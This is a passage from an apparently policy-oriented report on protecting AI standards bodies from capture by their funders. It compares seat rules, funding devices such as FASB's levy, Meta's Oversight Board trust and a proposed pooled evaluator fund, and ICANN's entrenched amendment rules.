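The cap of two appears to do worse than selling one seat to each company, which is in effect a cap of one. Two companies with two members each need only one more ally to reach five votes. But the sale guarantees funders all nine seats, while the cap only sets a maximum for each employer. If voters under the cap elect five people who do not work for any funder, the funders have no majority however closely they cooperate. A body that worries about several large companies acting together could also limit the total number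 of seats that all funders' employees may hold.

The number of companies that must agree is also a poor guide when they can easily agree. Five rivals might never settle on whose file format to adopt but quickly agree that a proposed safety audit costs too much.

Independent appointment removes the funders' votes, but funders may then try to influence whoever makes the appointments. Suppose a five-person panel chooses the committee's nine members, and five funders each name one person to the panel. Three funders can then decide who sits on the committee, even if no member works for any of them.

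Fixed, staggered terms slow this down. If nine members serve three-year terms and three seats come up each year, a captured panel can't fill a majority of seats until its second round of appointments, which gives outsiders a year to notice. This protection disappears if all nine terms end on the same day or the panel can dismiss members whenever it likes.

### Who appoints, removes and stands aside

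Climate standard setters have dealt with these questions for longer than most AI bodies. McGivern, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Climate Credibility*, compared five of them for Oxford Net Zero, a research group at the University of Oxford:

- the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which sets rules for counting emissions
- the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which writes standards for reporting on sustainability
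- ISO
- the IFRS Foundation, whose boards write accounting and sustainability disclosure standards
- SBTi

From October 2025 to June 2026 the researchers examined each body's governance, independence, strategy and technical process. They based their criteria on guidance from organisations such as the OECD and ISEAL, an association for sustainability standards, and compared the criteria with public documents, unpublished policies and answers from the bodies' staff. They did not score the five bodies or judge the quality of their standards.

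At SBTi, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, GRI and the IFRS Foundation, the governing board appoints the people who decide on standards, usually after a nominations committee has recommended them. Their independence therefore depends partly on who chose the board. The Council of Global Unions nominates candidates to be GRI's labour representatives. The IFRS Foundation reserves most trustee seats for particular regions, and a Monitoring Board of public authorities oversees the trustees. At ISO, the six national bodies that pay the most automatically receive seats on the 21-member Council (29% of the total), while the others have to win election. However, these six are national standards bodies, not companies, and the Council does not decide the content of individual standards.

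The five bodies usually limit members to two three-year terms. SBTi exempts its founding partners, which have permanent places on its board. These limits stop members from staying indefinitely, but a member who wants a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it. A single longer term would remove that incentive, though a poor appointee would stay longer.

Removal rules show whether a seat belongs to a person or to their employer. An MCP maintainer who changes jobs keeps the position. When an elected leader at the LF AI & Data Foundation leaves their company, the foundation holds a new election for the rest of the term. ETSI ties the vice-chairs of its board more closely to an organization, because each needs the support of a full member. If that member withdraws its support, the vice-chair must find another sponsor and then be reconfirmed by consensus or by 71% in a secret ballot.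 A company can therefore put a vice-chair's position in doubt without giving the board a reason. Python leaves removal to its core developers, who can dismiss a council member by a two-thirds vote, and employers have no formal role.

Recusal deals with narrower problems by keeping a member with a conflict of interest out of a decision. McGivern and colleagues found clear recusal rules at SBTi, ISO and the IFRS Foundation. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol can also take a topic off the agenda or remove the member altogether. SBTi lets trustees with some kinds of conflict stay in the discussion, which may allow others to draw on their knowledge but also lets them argue for their own side.

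Recusal works when only one or two members have a special interest in a decision. For example, a committee can ask one company's employee to leave while it decides whether that company's test method meets the standard. But if developers hold every seat, nobody would remain to vote on how strict the standard should be for all AI developers. A body needs enough members without ties to the industry before recusal can help with its most important decisions.

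### Keeping fundraisers away from technical staff

Even if funders have no seats on a committee, the standards body's staff may still convey what the funders want. A staff member who drafts a standard and also has to renew a large grant knows which clauses could make the renewal harder. Many bodies therefore assign fundraising and technical work to different people.

McGivern and colleagues found that all five bodies in the Oxford review have separate committees, with separate terms of reference, for donors and standards, and that the staff who manage donations report to the governing board. At SBTi, the Technical Council approves standards, and the chief executive can attend its meetings only as an observer and speak only when invited. These barriers are useful, but evidence of how the bodies are organised does not establish that technical staff are unaware of donors' wishes or ignore them.

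The Greenhouse Gas Protocol created a Donor Council in June 2025 to make its contact with donors more open. At the council, funders meet the steering committee and advise on funding and strategy. The council is not allowed to deal directly with the technical working groups or the Independent Standards Board, which approves the standards. The protocol publishes the council's minutes, including attendees' names.

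The reviewers nevertheless found that EY, an accounting and consulting firm that sat on the council and helped to pay for the protocol, was listed as a facilitator of the working group on forest carbon. EY also appears to have written a memo that summarised the experts' discussions for the decision-makers on the Independent Standards Board, since one footnote begins a point with "EY understands".

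The memo shows that a rule about meetings can fail to cover a funder that provides staff or services. It does not prove that a council member broke the council's rule, because it is dated 12 May 2025, more than six weeks before the Donor Council first met. A stronger rule would bar donors from facilitating working groups or summarising their discussions, whether or not they sit on a donor council.

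The checks on the boards were weaker. The IFRS Foundation's trustees assess their own performance every two years, and GRI's governing bodies assess theirs regularly. SBTi reviews its board only informally, when members seek re-election. At SBTi and the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the board is also responsible for checking that a new standard has gone through the proper process. That leaves no separate body to object if the board skips a step, as SBTi's staff accused the trustees of doing over carbon credits in 2024. McGivern and colleagues recommended a formal external mechanism for conflicts that involve the board.

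The IKEA Foundation, which has been one of SBTi's core funders, paid for the review and gave guidance throughout. The researchers still questioned how far SBTi executives' strategy shapes technical decisions, and whether SBTi's growing income from checking companies' targets might conflict with keeping the standard strict. These criticisms make a whitewash unlikely, but the foundation's role is a reason to be more cautious about the review's call for more long-term funding and about what it treats lightly, such as the power of large philanthropies. Outsiders also cannot check some of the evidence, because several of the policies the researchers read remain unpublished.

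### Advice without a vote

The main objection to excluding companies is that a standards body may lose their knowledge, and then their willingness to use its standards. An independent committee that has never run a large AI system might demand a test that no laboratory can perform. Companies that have no say might set up a rival body and adopt its rules instead.

Nalley offers some evidence for the value of including them. OpenAI and Anthropic jointly developed MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools show interactive displays inside a chat, and released it in January 2026. ChatGPT and Claude both adopted it. Nalley, who chairs the board of the foundation that now hosts MCP, credited its neutral governance with making this cooperation possible. The sequence of events only partly supports his view. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot already supported MCP when it joined the foundation in December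 2025, as Model Context Protocol reported at the time. These competitors had adopted the protocol while Anthropic still owned it and before any of them had a seat on the new board. Adopters may care more about usefulness than votes when a standard makes products work together, though that is less likely for a safety standard that adds costs.

Standards bodies can also draw on companies' knowledge without giving them votes. Expert working groups advised SBTi on the latest version of its main standard, but its Technical Council made the decisions. SBTi publishes the minutes of both. An AI standards body could similarly ask developers to explain what a proposed test costs and where it fails, and then leave the choice to people who do not work for them.

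This separation is weakest where the voters cannot check the advice. If a developer tells the committee that a test would take six months, an independent member may have no way of knowing whether six weeks would be enough. Whoever writes the first draft or summarises the discussion can also narrow the choices before anyone votes, as the EY memo illustrates. A body can reduce the problem by hiring its own engineers, asking competing companies for evidence and publishing the advice, but each costs money or slows the work.

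Advice also tends to come from those who can afford to give it. McGivern and colleagues suggested matching the balance of members to the type of standard. Companies know best what is practical in standards for carrying out a task, but they should not dominate the rules for measuring their own performance. In AI, this would give developers more say over how agents exchange data than over how to score a model's safety.

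A body with strong rules can also weaken them by working with a body that has looser rules. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol names the members of its working groups, while ISO does not name its experts. After the two began writing standards together, Danny Cullenward resigned from the protocol's Independent Standards Board in June 2026. Among other concerns, he objected that the joint groups had confidential members and leaned heavily towards industry. ISO argues that its experts contribute to a national position and that naming them would make them seem more influential than they are. That is a reason to publish the national position alongside the names, but the position alone does not show outsiders which companies wrote the draft.

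### The ten principles of the 2026 open letter

Campaign groups have turned many of these concerns into demands. Forty-four organisations, including Oxfam, Transparency International and the Union of Concerned Scientists, signed the 2026 open letter *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*. They called on bodies that write standards for companies to commit to ten principles:

1. Disclose funding sources, amounts and conditions.
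2. Define each group of stakeholders precisely.
3. Prevent any one interest from dominating.
4. Make consultations accessible to people with few resources.
5. Show what happened to each contribution.
6. Publish the criteria for decisions.
7. Treat climate science and human rights law as fixed foundations.
8. Control conflicts of interest, with public registers and waiting periods for people who move between the body and industry.
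9. Keep auditors independent of the companies they assess.
10. Design standards that require continuing improvement.

Several of the demands match gaps that the Oxford researchers found.

| What the signatories want | What McGivern and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Public figures for each source of funding | The IFRS Foundation gives amounts for each donor, and GRI does so for some income |
| Public policies on which money to accept | None of the five publishes its policy |
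| Open procedures for selecting representatives | The IFRS Foundation and ISO publish how they select board members, and GRI advertises vacancies |
| A formal way to resolve conflicts involving the body itself | Formal checks on boards are largely missing |

The signatories are stricter than the researchers about who chooses members. They want industry to have no part in selecting other groups' representatives. This would fix the problem in the nine-seat example, where funders lose their votes but still control the panel that appoints members. The signatories also want definitions precise enough to stop a body from hiding commercial interests inside a broad category, a problem already seen with the consultants on Europe's AI committee.

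Yet the letter contains no ban on selling board seats, no limit on members per employer and no requirement to separate fundraisers from technical staff. The Agentic AI Foundation already publishes its membership fees and what they buy, which partly meets the first principle. It would have more difficulty meeting the third, because technology companies hold most of its board seats and platinum members hold every seat on its technical committee. The signatories' definition groups together all the companies whose activities a standard governs, which makes it hard for a body to argue that rival companies are separate interests and that none of them dominates.

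## Collecting money that payers cannot withhold

To be safe from a funder's threat to leave, a standards body needs income that does not depend on any one payer's goodwill. It could collect a fee that companies owe by law, hold donations in a trust that the donor cannot empty, balance industry money with public money, or live on income from a business or an endowment. All of these have worked to some extent, but usually someone other than the payer can then cut the money.

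### How long a reserve lasts

The seriousness of a threat to leave depends on the funder's share of the budget and on the body's savings. Suppose a body spends B a year, one funder supplies a share s of that amount, and the body has a reserve R. When the funder leaves, the body is short by s × B each year. If it keeps spending at the same rate and finds no new money, the reserve lasts for T years:

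T = R / (s × B)

For a body that spends $20 million a year and has $10 million in reserve, the results are:

| Funder's share | Yearly gap after it leaves | How long $10 million lasts | Reserve needed to last three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $6 million | 20 months | $18 million |
| 60% | $12 million | 10 months | $36 million |
| 100% | $20 million | 6 months | $60 million |

The body can compare how long its reserves would cover a lost contribution with how long it would need to replace the money. If finding new funders takes a year, a body that gets 30% of its money from one company can refuse that company's demands and carry on as before. If the company provided 60%, the body would run out of money two months before it found new funders.

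If two funders that each provide 30% of a standards body's funding leave together, the body loses as much as if a single 60% funder had left. This is a real possibility when both are AI companies that dislike the same draft. The Science Based Targets initiative got 61% of its funding from two philanthropies, so it would have needed a reserve of about seven months' spending to last a year without them.

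A contract that requires a funder to give a year's notice and keep paying during it gives the body 12 more months, whatever the funder's share. But the formula gives an upper estimate, because staff may start leaving as soon as they hear that the funder is withdrawing, and donors may have restricted part of the reserve to particular projects.

### A fee that companies owe by law

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes accounting rules for US companies. Before 2002, its parent organisation relied on sales of publications and on voluntary contributions, many from accounting firms and from companies that had to follow the rules. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress used section 109 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to replace the contributions with a levy. According to the U.S. Code's *Accounting standards*, the aim was "an independent, stable source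 of funding".

The money reaches FASB in four steps:

1. FASB adopts a budget at least a month before its financial year begins.
2. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, reviews the fee. The total cannot exceed the expenses in the budget.
3. A collection agent divides the fee among companies that issue shares, in proportion to their average market value over the previous 12 months.
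4. The companies pay, and FASB decides how to spend the money within its budget.

Suppose the fee is $29 million and the companies that owe it are worth $60 trillion in total. A company worth $3 trillion would owe 5% of the fee, or $1.45 million, and one worth $600 million would owe $290. Neither could lower its bill by objecting to a standard.

In 2024, 8,706 companies paid a total of $42.9 million, according to CFO Dive, an average of about $4,900. Most probably paid far less. Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit* reported that in early bills from the audit overseer created by the same law, the 1,000 largest companies owed 87% of the total, while nearly two thirds of all companies owed $1,000 or less. A large company can therefore supply a noticeable share of the budget, but it cannot threaten to withhold that money.

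The fee covers only part of FASB's costs. In 2026 it fell by 11% to about $29.2 million, while budgeted expenses were $55.3 million. The rest comes from publishing and investments. The law allows this income as long as the SEC does not think it endangers FASB's independence.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects and disciplines the firms that audit public companies. Most of its money comes from those companies, with a smaller share from brokers and dealers. An audit firm that dislikes an inspection therefore has little money to withhold. FASB lacks this extra separation, because the companies that pay its fee must also follow its standards.

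### The government's hold over a levy

Companies cannot refuse to pay a levy, but the government can reduce it. By law, the fees that fund FASB and the PCAOB are not public money, and neither body needs Congress to appropriate its funds. But the SEC reviews FASB's fee each year and must approve both the PCAOB's fee and its whole budget.

The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) describes the budget process. The PCAOB sent the SEC an outline of its plans in March 2025, and the SEC replied with general guidance. The SEC then reviewed a preliminary budget and responded formally in November. The PCAOB adopted its budget in December, and the SEC approved it on 22 January 2026. The PCAOB therefore had months to learn what the SEC wanted before it voted.

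The final budget was $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before. *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (Ho, 2026) reported that the fee fell by 18.4%, the chair's pay by 52% and the other board members' pay by 42%. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, presented the cuts as fiscal discipline, and he had already voted against a PCAOB budget in 2007 because of board members' pay. Jack Castonguay, an accounting scholar at Hofstra University, told CFO Dive that the SEC wanted the PCAOB to "do less with less", and warned that it might inspect fewer audits. Both explanations could be true. Either way, the SEC cut the fee by almost a fifth in one year, which no single company could have done.

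The legal statement that the fees are not public money also did not fully protect them. The White House budget office applied automatic federal spending cuts to the PCAOB, which had to hold back 5.7% of its 2026 budget, or $20.6 million. The immediate effect was small, because $22.8 million held back in 2025 became available at the same time.

Congress threatened FASB more directly. In December 2023 FASB issued a standard that requires companies to disclose more about their income taxes, including which countries and states receive at least 5% of the total. Fifteen House Republicans had opposed it that year, arguing that foreign competitors would learn too much about US companies' tax strategies.

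On 20 July 2025 the House Appropriations Committee released a spending bill that would have blocked FASB's budget unless FASB withdrew the standard, as Bloomberg Law's *GOP Targets Accounting Board Funds Over Tax Disclosure Rules* (2025) reported. The bill barred the SEC from using its own funds to review or approve the budget, according to the committee's *Financial Services and General Government Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025), but left the levy in place. If this had stopped FASB from collecting the levy, FASB would have lost about 53% of the funding in its 2026 budget. Each $10 million in reserve would have covered the gap for roughly four months.

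The committee complained that FASB had not independently and thoroughly analyzed the standard's costs and benefits. Andrew Belnap, an accounting scholar at the University of Texas, thought some of the companies' concerns were reasonable, including the extra work and the risk of helping competitors. But he argued in Bloomberg Government's *Congress Holds the Power to Tax, Not to Decide Accounting Rules* (2025) that investors would trust financial statements less if politicians used funding to dictate accounting rules.

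The threat failed when the spending law that President Trump signed in November 2025 left the provision out. FASB's chair, Richard Jones, told reporters that companies would apply the standard in that year's accounts, though CFO Dive reported that he did not rule out withdrawing it under serious pressure. The House committee's next bill, in April 2026, also omitted the provision, but Flook and Leddy noted in *House Panel Advances Bill Slashing IRS Enforcement Budget, SEC Funds* that the committee still told the SEC in the accompanying report to suggest ways to make the standard less burdensome.

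A levy is considerably safer than donations because FASB's opponents had to publish their demand and get it through both houses of Congress, whereas a voluntary funder can make its threat in private. It is hard to know whether the episode will make FASB more cautious about the next standard that powerful members of Congress dislike.

### A trust that the donor cannot empty

Even without a law requiring payment, a donor can give several years' money at once and give up the right to take it back. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, which rules on disputed posts on Facebook and Instagram and advises the company on its policies. The board's decisions bind the company that pays for it, though the board does not write technical standards.

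*An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (Harris, 2019) announced an initial $130 million from Facebook, now Meta. This was supposed to last at least six years or so, at about $21.7 million a year. A trust company in Delaware holds the money. Individual trustees decide by majority vote how much to pass to a separate company, which pays the board's members and staff.

The Oversight Board Trust's *Deed of Amendment* (2023) gives the terms in full. Meta cannot revoke the trust, so it cannot punish an unwelcome ruling by stopping next month's salaries. However, apart from some narrow exceptions, nobody has to add more money. Meta also has other powers:

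- It appoints the trustees and chooses their chair.
- The trustees need its consent to change the deed, form a new company or move money to another trust.
- Without its consent, the trust can invest its cash only in a US government money market fund.
- It receives monthly accounts, so it can see how long the money will last.

Meta gave its Oversight Board another $150 million in July 2022, according to Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022). The Board described this as part of a commitment to ongoing support. In April 2026, however, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year, planned more cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might then end it. The unnamed sources blamed budget pressure and changing priorities, not a particular ruling. Tech Brew's *Meta may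 cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) noted that Meta was also dismantling much of its content moderation that year.

The following month the board's co-chair, Carozza, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* enough new money to keep the board running through 2028. The amount was $13 million, according to Heise's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*. That was less than 9% of the 2022 contribution.

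The trust has protected the money Meta already gave, but the board still needs Meta for the next payment, so its members have more reason to avoid offending Meta as the balance falls. To prevent this, a donor could promise each new payment while the trust still holds several years of funding, or give enough at the start for investment returns to cover the board's costs.

The consent rules could restrict the trust even after Meta stops paying. According to Platformer, one option was for the trust to create a new company that would do similar work for other technology firms. The trust's purpose already allows work for other platforms, but the trustees would need Meta's consent to form the company. A standards body could avoid this problem by ending a donor's consent rights when the donor stops contributing.

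### Public and industry money with separate reviewers

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a US organisation that funds research on air pollution, gets money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry. The EPA sets emission limits that carmakers have to meet, so each side has a reason to watch for bias towards the other.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) includes HEI among its models for funding AI evaluators. HEI's Research Committee chooses and oversees the studies. A separate Review Committee assesses the results, because scientists who chose a project might be slow to admit that it had failed. The two committees work independently of each other and of the sponsors.

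Under this arrangement, HEI has produced results that carmakers had little reason to welcome. In 2000 it published a reanalysis that broadly confirmed the findings of two large studies linking fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. One such result doesn't prove that sponsors never influence the choice of projects, but it is better evidence of HEI's independence than its formal structure is.

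An AI standards body could have one committee write a standard and another check whether the evidence supports it. Without its own staff or access to independent test results, the second committee would have to rely on the first's account of the evidence.

Joint funding still leaves a standards body exposed if either funder withholds its share. If government and industry each pay half of a $20 million budget, losing either would leave a gap of $10 million a year, which a $10 million reserve would cover for 12 months. The two funders also don't limit each other's influence if they want the same thing. A government that hopes to help its own AI companies may want light safety rules as much as the companies do.

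### Income from a business or an endowment

The Internet Society, a US non-profit, gets most of its income from its subsidiary, Public Interest Registry, which runs the .org internet domain. People and organisations pay for .org names through retailers. The Internet Society uses part of this income to support the IETF's work on internet protocols. The IETF also receives meeting fees and sponsorship.

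More than ten million .org names are registered, and hardly anyone would give one up over a dispute about an IETF protocol. A technology company that dislikes a draft therefore cannot cut off this income. The IETF instead depends on the Internet Society's willingness to keep supporting it, and the Internet Society depends on ICANN, which coordinates internet names and grants the contract to run .org.

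In November 2019 the Internet Society agreed to sell the .org registry to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. The sale would have replaced its yearly income from the registry with an endowment. Spending 4% of the price each year would have given it about $45 million a year. Many non-profits objected, partly because they feared that a profit-seeking owner would raise the price of .org names. ICANN refused its consent in April 2020, and the sale collapsed.

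An endowment frees a body from depending on customers or donors, but at the same 4% spending rate it must be 25 times the body's annual budget. A standards body with a $20 million annual budget would need $500 million. The Oversight Board would have needed about $540 million, more than four times Facebook's first contribution. The endowment's donors can also choose the first trustees and write the purpose, so their influence may last long after they have paid. Poor investments or overspending can still ruin the body, though usually over several years.

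An AI standards body has few obvious ways to earn money that are as harmless as running the .org registry. It could sell certificates to companies that meet its standards, but it would earn more by making those standards easier to meet.

### A pooled fund for AI evaluators

In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues proposed a different use for compulsory fees. They were writing about independent verification organisations, which assess whether an AI system meets set requirements. AI companies now often choose and pay their own evaluators, so an evaluator that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies had a similar reason before the 2008 financial crisis, because banks could take a risky security to another agency if the first refused it a top rating.

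Kalkar and colleagues would separate the payment from the choice:

1. A law obliges AI companies to pay into a common fund in advance. The fee depends on the amount and complexity of the evaluation work.
2. A fund administrator collects the money. Neither AI companies nor evaluators have any role in governing it.
3. An independent committee, whose members serve fixed terms, assigns each job to an evaluator that an oversight body has approved.
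4. The administrator pays the evaluator for completing agreed stages of work, whatever the result.

A company may object to an evaluator that has a documented conflict of interest or lacks the right qualifications, but it cannot choose the replacement. Companies may give technical advice about the work but cannot vote on who gets it. Evaluators do not earn more for finding more faults, because that would give them an incentive to report too many. The administrator does not see the findings, because they might affect how it treats the evaluator.

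The fund has five accounts: ordinary evaluations, a protected reserve, grants for better methods and new evaluators, public reporting, and administration. The reserve would pay for repeat tests and incident responses, and neither the companies nor the first evaluator could veto its use.

Nobody has tested the whole arrangement, and several of the institutions it needs do not exist. The evidence for it comes from comparisons with bodies such as the PCAOB and with the fees that drug companies have paid towards US regulatory reviews since 1992. Kalkar and colleagues are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and compulsory funding would help organisations in their field. Their plan would probably remove the incentive to please a paying client, but a public body would approve the fund's budget and fees and could put pressure on the fund, as the SEC can on the PCAOB.

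### Adapting the pooled fund to standards

A standards body could use the first two steps almost unchanged. The law would require companies to pay, and an administrator they do not control would hold the money. The administrator could release the budget on fixed dates, whether or not payers liked the latest draft. A protected reserve and an annual independent audit would also work for either kind of organisation.

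A standards body could not base its fee on the work it does for each company, as an evaluator can, because a standard serves a whole industry. FASB's formula instead divides the cost according to market value. That would be awkward to apply to AI developers whose shares do not trade publicly, and a large technology company's market value may have little to do with its AI business. Revenue from AI or spending on computing power would fit better, though companies could argue about how to measure them.

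If an evaluator does poor work, the fund can send the next job to a competitor. This doesn't work for standards bodies, because an industry usually needs a single agreed standard. A poor standards body may keep its place for years unless other rules allow someone to replace its leaders. Paying for completed stages is also risky, because a body that earns money when it publishes has a reason to rush or to write standards that nobody needs.

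The administrator also cannot avoid knowing what the body decided, because standards are public. Multi-year budgets could reduce the temptation to punish a particular decision. The SEC's annual reviews of the FASB's fee offer less protection, and they can come after the year has started. The SEC issued its *Order Regarding Review of Financial Accounting Standards Board (“FASB”) Accounting Support Fee* (2025) on 17 January of the year the fee was to cover.

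Even a secure fee would not guarantee access to companies' knowledge, because it is much harder for a law to make an AI developer's engineers give candid advice about a proposed test than to make the developer pay $1 million. Kalkar and colleagues' proposal also has no account for running a standards body, although they expect one to define acceptable test methods and the minimum requirements for an evaluation. The closest of their five accounts gives grants for reusable methods.

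Where no law imposes a levy, companies can sign a contract that works somewhat like one. Clothing brands that join the International Accord, a factory safety agreement, pay fees on a sliding scale into a common budget. But brands can decline to join. An AI standards body using such a contract could require members to commit to several years of payments, but it would still have to persuade them to renew.

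### When the government is the funder

A government that pays for a body can also change that body's purpose without cutting its budget. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency. The institute was meant to develop guidance and tests for the safety of advanced AI.

On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre would still test AI systems for risks such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. The administration also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to oppose foreign regulations that it considered burdensome for US companies. The Commerce Department presented the change as a move towards innovation and away from excessive regulation.

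Some of the technical work therefore continued, and an elected government may legitimately change its agencies' priorities. The change still matters to anyone who relies on public money for independence. The institute was part of a government department and had no charter of its own, so Lutnick could make the change without a vote in Congress or the consent of an independent board, and a large reserve would not have prevented it.

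FASB is better protected in this respect because it belongs to a private non-profit organisation. The Commerce Secretary cannot rename it or rewrite its purpose, although the SEC can reduce its fee or stop recognising its standards.

### Who can cut the money

| Device | Who can cut it | How fast | Likely warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy with a yearly review (FASB) | Congress, or the SEC in its review | In the next budget year | Months if Congress has to pass a law |
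| Levy with full budget approval (PCAOB) | The SEC or Congress | In the next budget year | Several months of budget talks |
| Irrevocable trust (Oversight Board) | The donor, but only by refusing new money | When the balance runs out | Years if the donor states its plans early |
| Joint public and industry money (HEI) | Either side | When a grant or budget period ends | Depends on the grant terms |
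| Business income (.org) | Customers, the parent body or whoever grants the contract | Slowly through lost sales, or at once if the contract ends | A known contract date or falling sales |
| Endowment | Nobody outside, though losses can shrink it | Usually over years | Falling balances in the accounts |
| Pooled fund (proposed) | Lawmakers or the public body that approves fees | At the next fee decision | Depends on the law |
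| Government department (US AI centre) | Congress for the money, ministers for the remit | Yearly for money, immediately for a new remit | Little or none for a new remit |

A standards body can combine these devices so that no single person can cut all its income. For example, one with a $20 million budget could get $12 million from a levy and $8 million from an endowment. At a 4% spending rate, the endowment would need to be about $200 million. If the government blocked the levy for a year, the body would need $12 million in reserve to keep operating unchanged.

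## How amendment rules are entrenched

If a simple majority of a standards body's board can amend its charter, one board meeting can remove both the rule that keeps funders off the technical committee and the protection that stops them from withholding the body's income. The same majority can sell seats on the committee. The charter's drafters have to decide which clauses should be hard for a later board to change, and consider who might try to change them.

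### Five ways to protect a clause

A hypothetical standards body has a nine-person board and a charter that limits employees of AI companies to a third of the seats on its technical committee. Some of the directors want to delete that limit.

The simplest way to entrench a rule is to require a supermajority to amend it. If the charter requires three quarters of a nine-member board, deleting the limit takes seven votes, so a faction of five or six cannot do it and any three directors can block it. A supermajority rule cannot stop a change that almost every director wants, and if the directors all come from one industry, that may be the change most worth stopping. On the Agentic AI Foundation's governing board, a three-quarters rule would do little to stop an amendment that suited all the technology companies.

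The charter can also require a second body, such as an assembly of members, to approve the amendment. Even a unanimous board then cannot act alone, unless the same people control both bodies. For example, if the Agentic AI Foundation's technical committee had to confirm its board's amendments, the same eight companies would vote in both bodies.

Delaying an amendment works against majorities that depend on surprise or that will not last. A charter can require public notice before the vote, or a second vote after a fixed time. Sweden's parliament has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. On a nine-member board where three terms end each year, a third of the members could change between two votes held a year apart. Notice alone can also be useful. At the Science Based Targets initiative, a notice period would have let staff object to the plan for carbon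 credits before the trustees announced it. But a patient majority can wait out any delay, especially if its members choose their own successors.

An outside consent holder can block an amendment even if funders have captured the board and the membership. But the consent holder may have interests of its own. Meta's consent rights over the Oversight Board's trust deed, for example, protect the funder's control instead of limiting it.

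The strictest device is a clause that nobody may amend. Germany's constitution, for instance, forbids amendments that affect its basic principles of human dignity and democracy. Such a clause cannot be changed through the amendment procedure, even to correct a mistake. For example, a permanent limit on employees of "companies that train AI models" would become absurd if nearly every large company trained one. An unamendable clause also does not stop a board from closing the body and founding another. Lawyers disagree about whether a clause can validly forbid its own repeal.

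### Protecting the amendment rule itself

Suppose the limit on company employees needs a three-quarters vote, but a simple majority can change the amendment rule. Five of the nine directors can then get rid of the limit in two steps:

1. They amend the amendment rule so that a simple majority can change any clause.
2. They delete the limit with the same five votes.

A clause is only as safe as the easier of two votes: the vote to change the clause and the vote to change the rule that protects it. If changing the clause takes three-quarters of the vote but changing the rule takes less, a smaller majority can repeal the rule and then change the clause. Both votes comply with the charter, so the three-quarters requirement only adds a vote. Double entrenchment prevents this by applying the strict threshold to the amendment rule as well.

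Directors can still get around a supermajority requirement by enlarging the board. If five of nine directors can add seats by an ordinary vote and fill them, they can appoint seven allies and control 12 of 16 votes, which is exactly three quarters. A careful charter therefore also protects the size of the board, the way directors get their seats, and the quorum. If a second body must consent to amendments, the charter has to protect that body's membership and voting rules too.

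### ICANN's protected list

ICANN, the Californian non-profit that blocked the sale of the .org registry, protects all of these. It makes domain-name policy rather than technical standards, but its amendment rules are unusually detailed, and it publishes the documents each time it uses them.

Before 2016, ICANN's board could generally change a bylaw by a two-thirds vote. ICANN also had a contract with the US government for the IANA functions, the central record-keeping for internet names and addresses. *Fundamental Bylaws*, a proposal from CCWG-Accountability, a working group of ICANN's participants, described that relationship as some assurance that ICANN's basic character would not change without wide agreement. Because the contract was due to end, the working group wanted the board to share its authority over the most important bylaws. Its draft required approval from 75% of directors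 and 75% of the community's votes to change them. The rules that took effect on 1 October 2016 kept the 75% threshold for directors but replaced the community threshold with a count across five groups.

Those groups form a separate association, the Empowered Community:

- the Address Supporting Organization, for the regional registries that distribute internet addresses
- the Country Code Names Supporting Organization, for managers of national domains such as .de
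- the Generic Names Supporting Organization, for businesses and others concerned with domains such as .com
- the At-Large Advisory Committee, for individual internet users
- the Governmental Advisory Committee, for governments

The Empowered Community can sue ICANN to enforce its rights, so the board cannot safely ignore a refusal. But the two bodies are partly linked, because four of the community's groups together nominate seven of the 16 voting directors, and groups also send delegates to the committee that nominates eight more.

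Article 25 of ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* lists the provisions that count as Fundamental Bylaws. They cover:

- ICANN's mission, commitments and core values
- the procedures for reconsideration, independent review and mediation
- the Empowered Community's membership, powers and voting rules
- the board's size, selection, terms, removal and quorum
- oversight of the IANA functions, including a process for separating them from ICANN
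- budgets, strategic plans, inspection of records and outside investigations
- the sale of all or nearly all of ICANN's assets
- follow-up work on accountability left over from 2016
- Article 25 itself

Because Article 25 contains the list, the board cannot remove an item from it by the easier route. Adding a friendly sixth group to the Empowered Community or dissolving the association also requires the same approval as a fundamental amendment. ICANN's articles of incorporation have the same protection.

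The working group wanted only critical matters on the list because it thought making every bylaw equally hard to change would harm accountability. It left off the rule that keeps ICANN's main office in Los Angeles. Comments on its first draft had split evenly on whether to protect that rule, and governments were among the strong opponents.

### The two tracks

Only ICANN's board can formally propose an amendment to the bylaws, although community groups often ask for one. The board posts a draft for public comment, revises it if necessary and votes. The bylaws and ICANN's *Bylaws Playbook* (2025) set out the steps after the vote.

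For a standard bylaw, two thirds of all directors must approve. Then:

1. For 21 days after the board's notice, any individual may ask one of the five groups to seek rejection. If no group accepts such a petition, the amendment takes effect on the 30th day.
2. A group that accepts one has until seven days after that period to win the support of a second group.
3. If it succeeds, ICANN holds a public forum, normally within 21 days.
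4. The five groups have another 21 days to support rejection, object to it or abstain. The amendment becomes void if at least three support rejection and no more than one objects.

For a fundamental bylaw, three quarters of all directors must approve. Then:

1. ICANN holds a public forum within 30 days or at its next public meeting, whether or not anyone has complained.
2. The five groups have 21 days to support the amendment, object to it or abstain.
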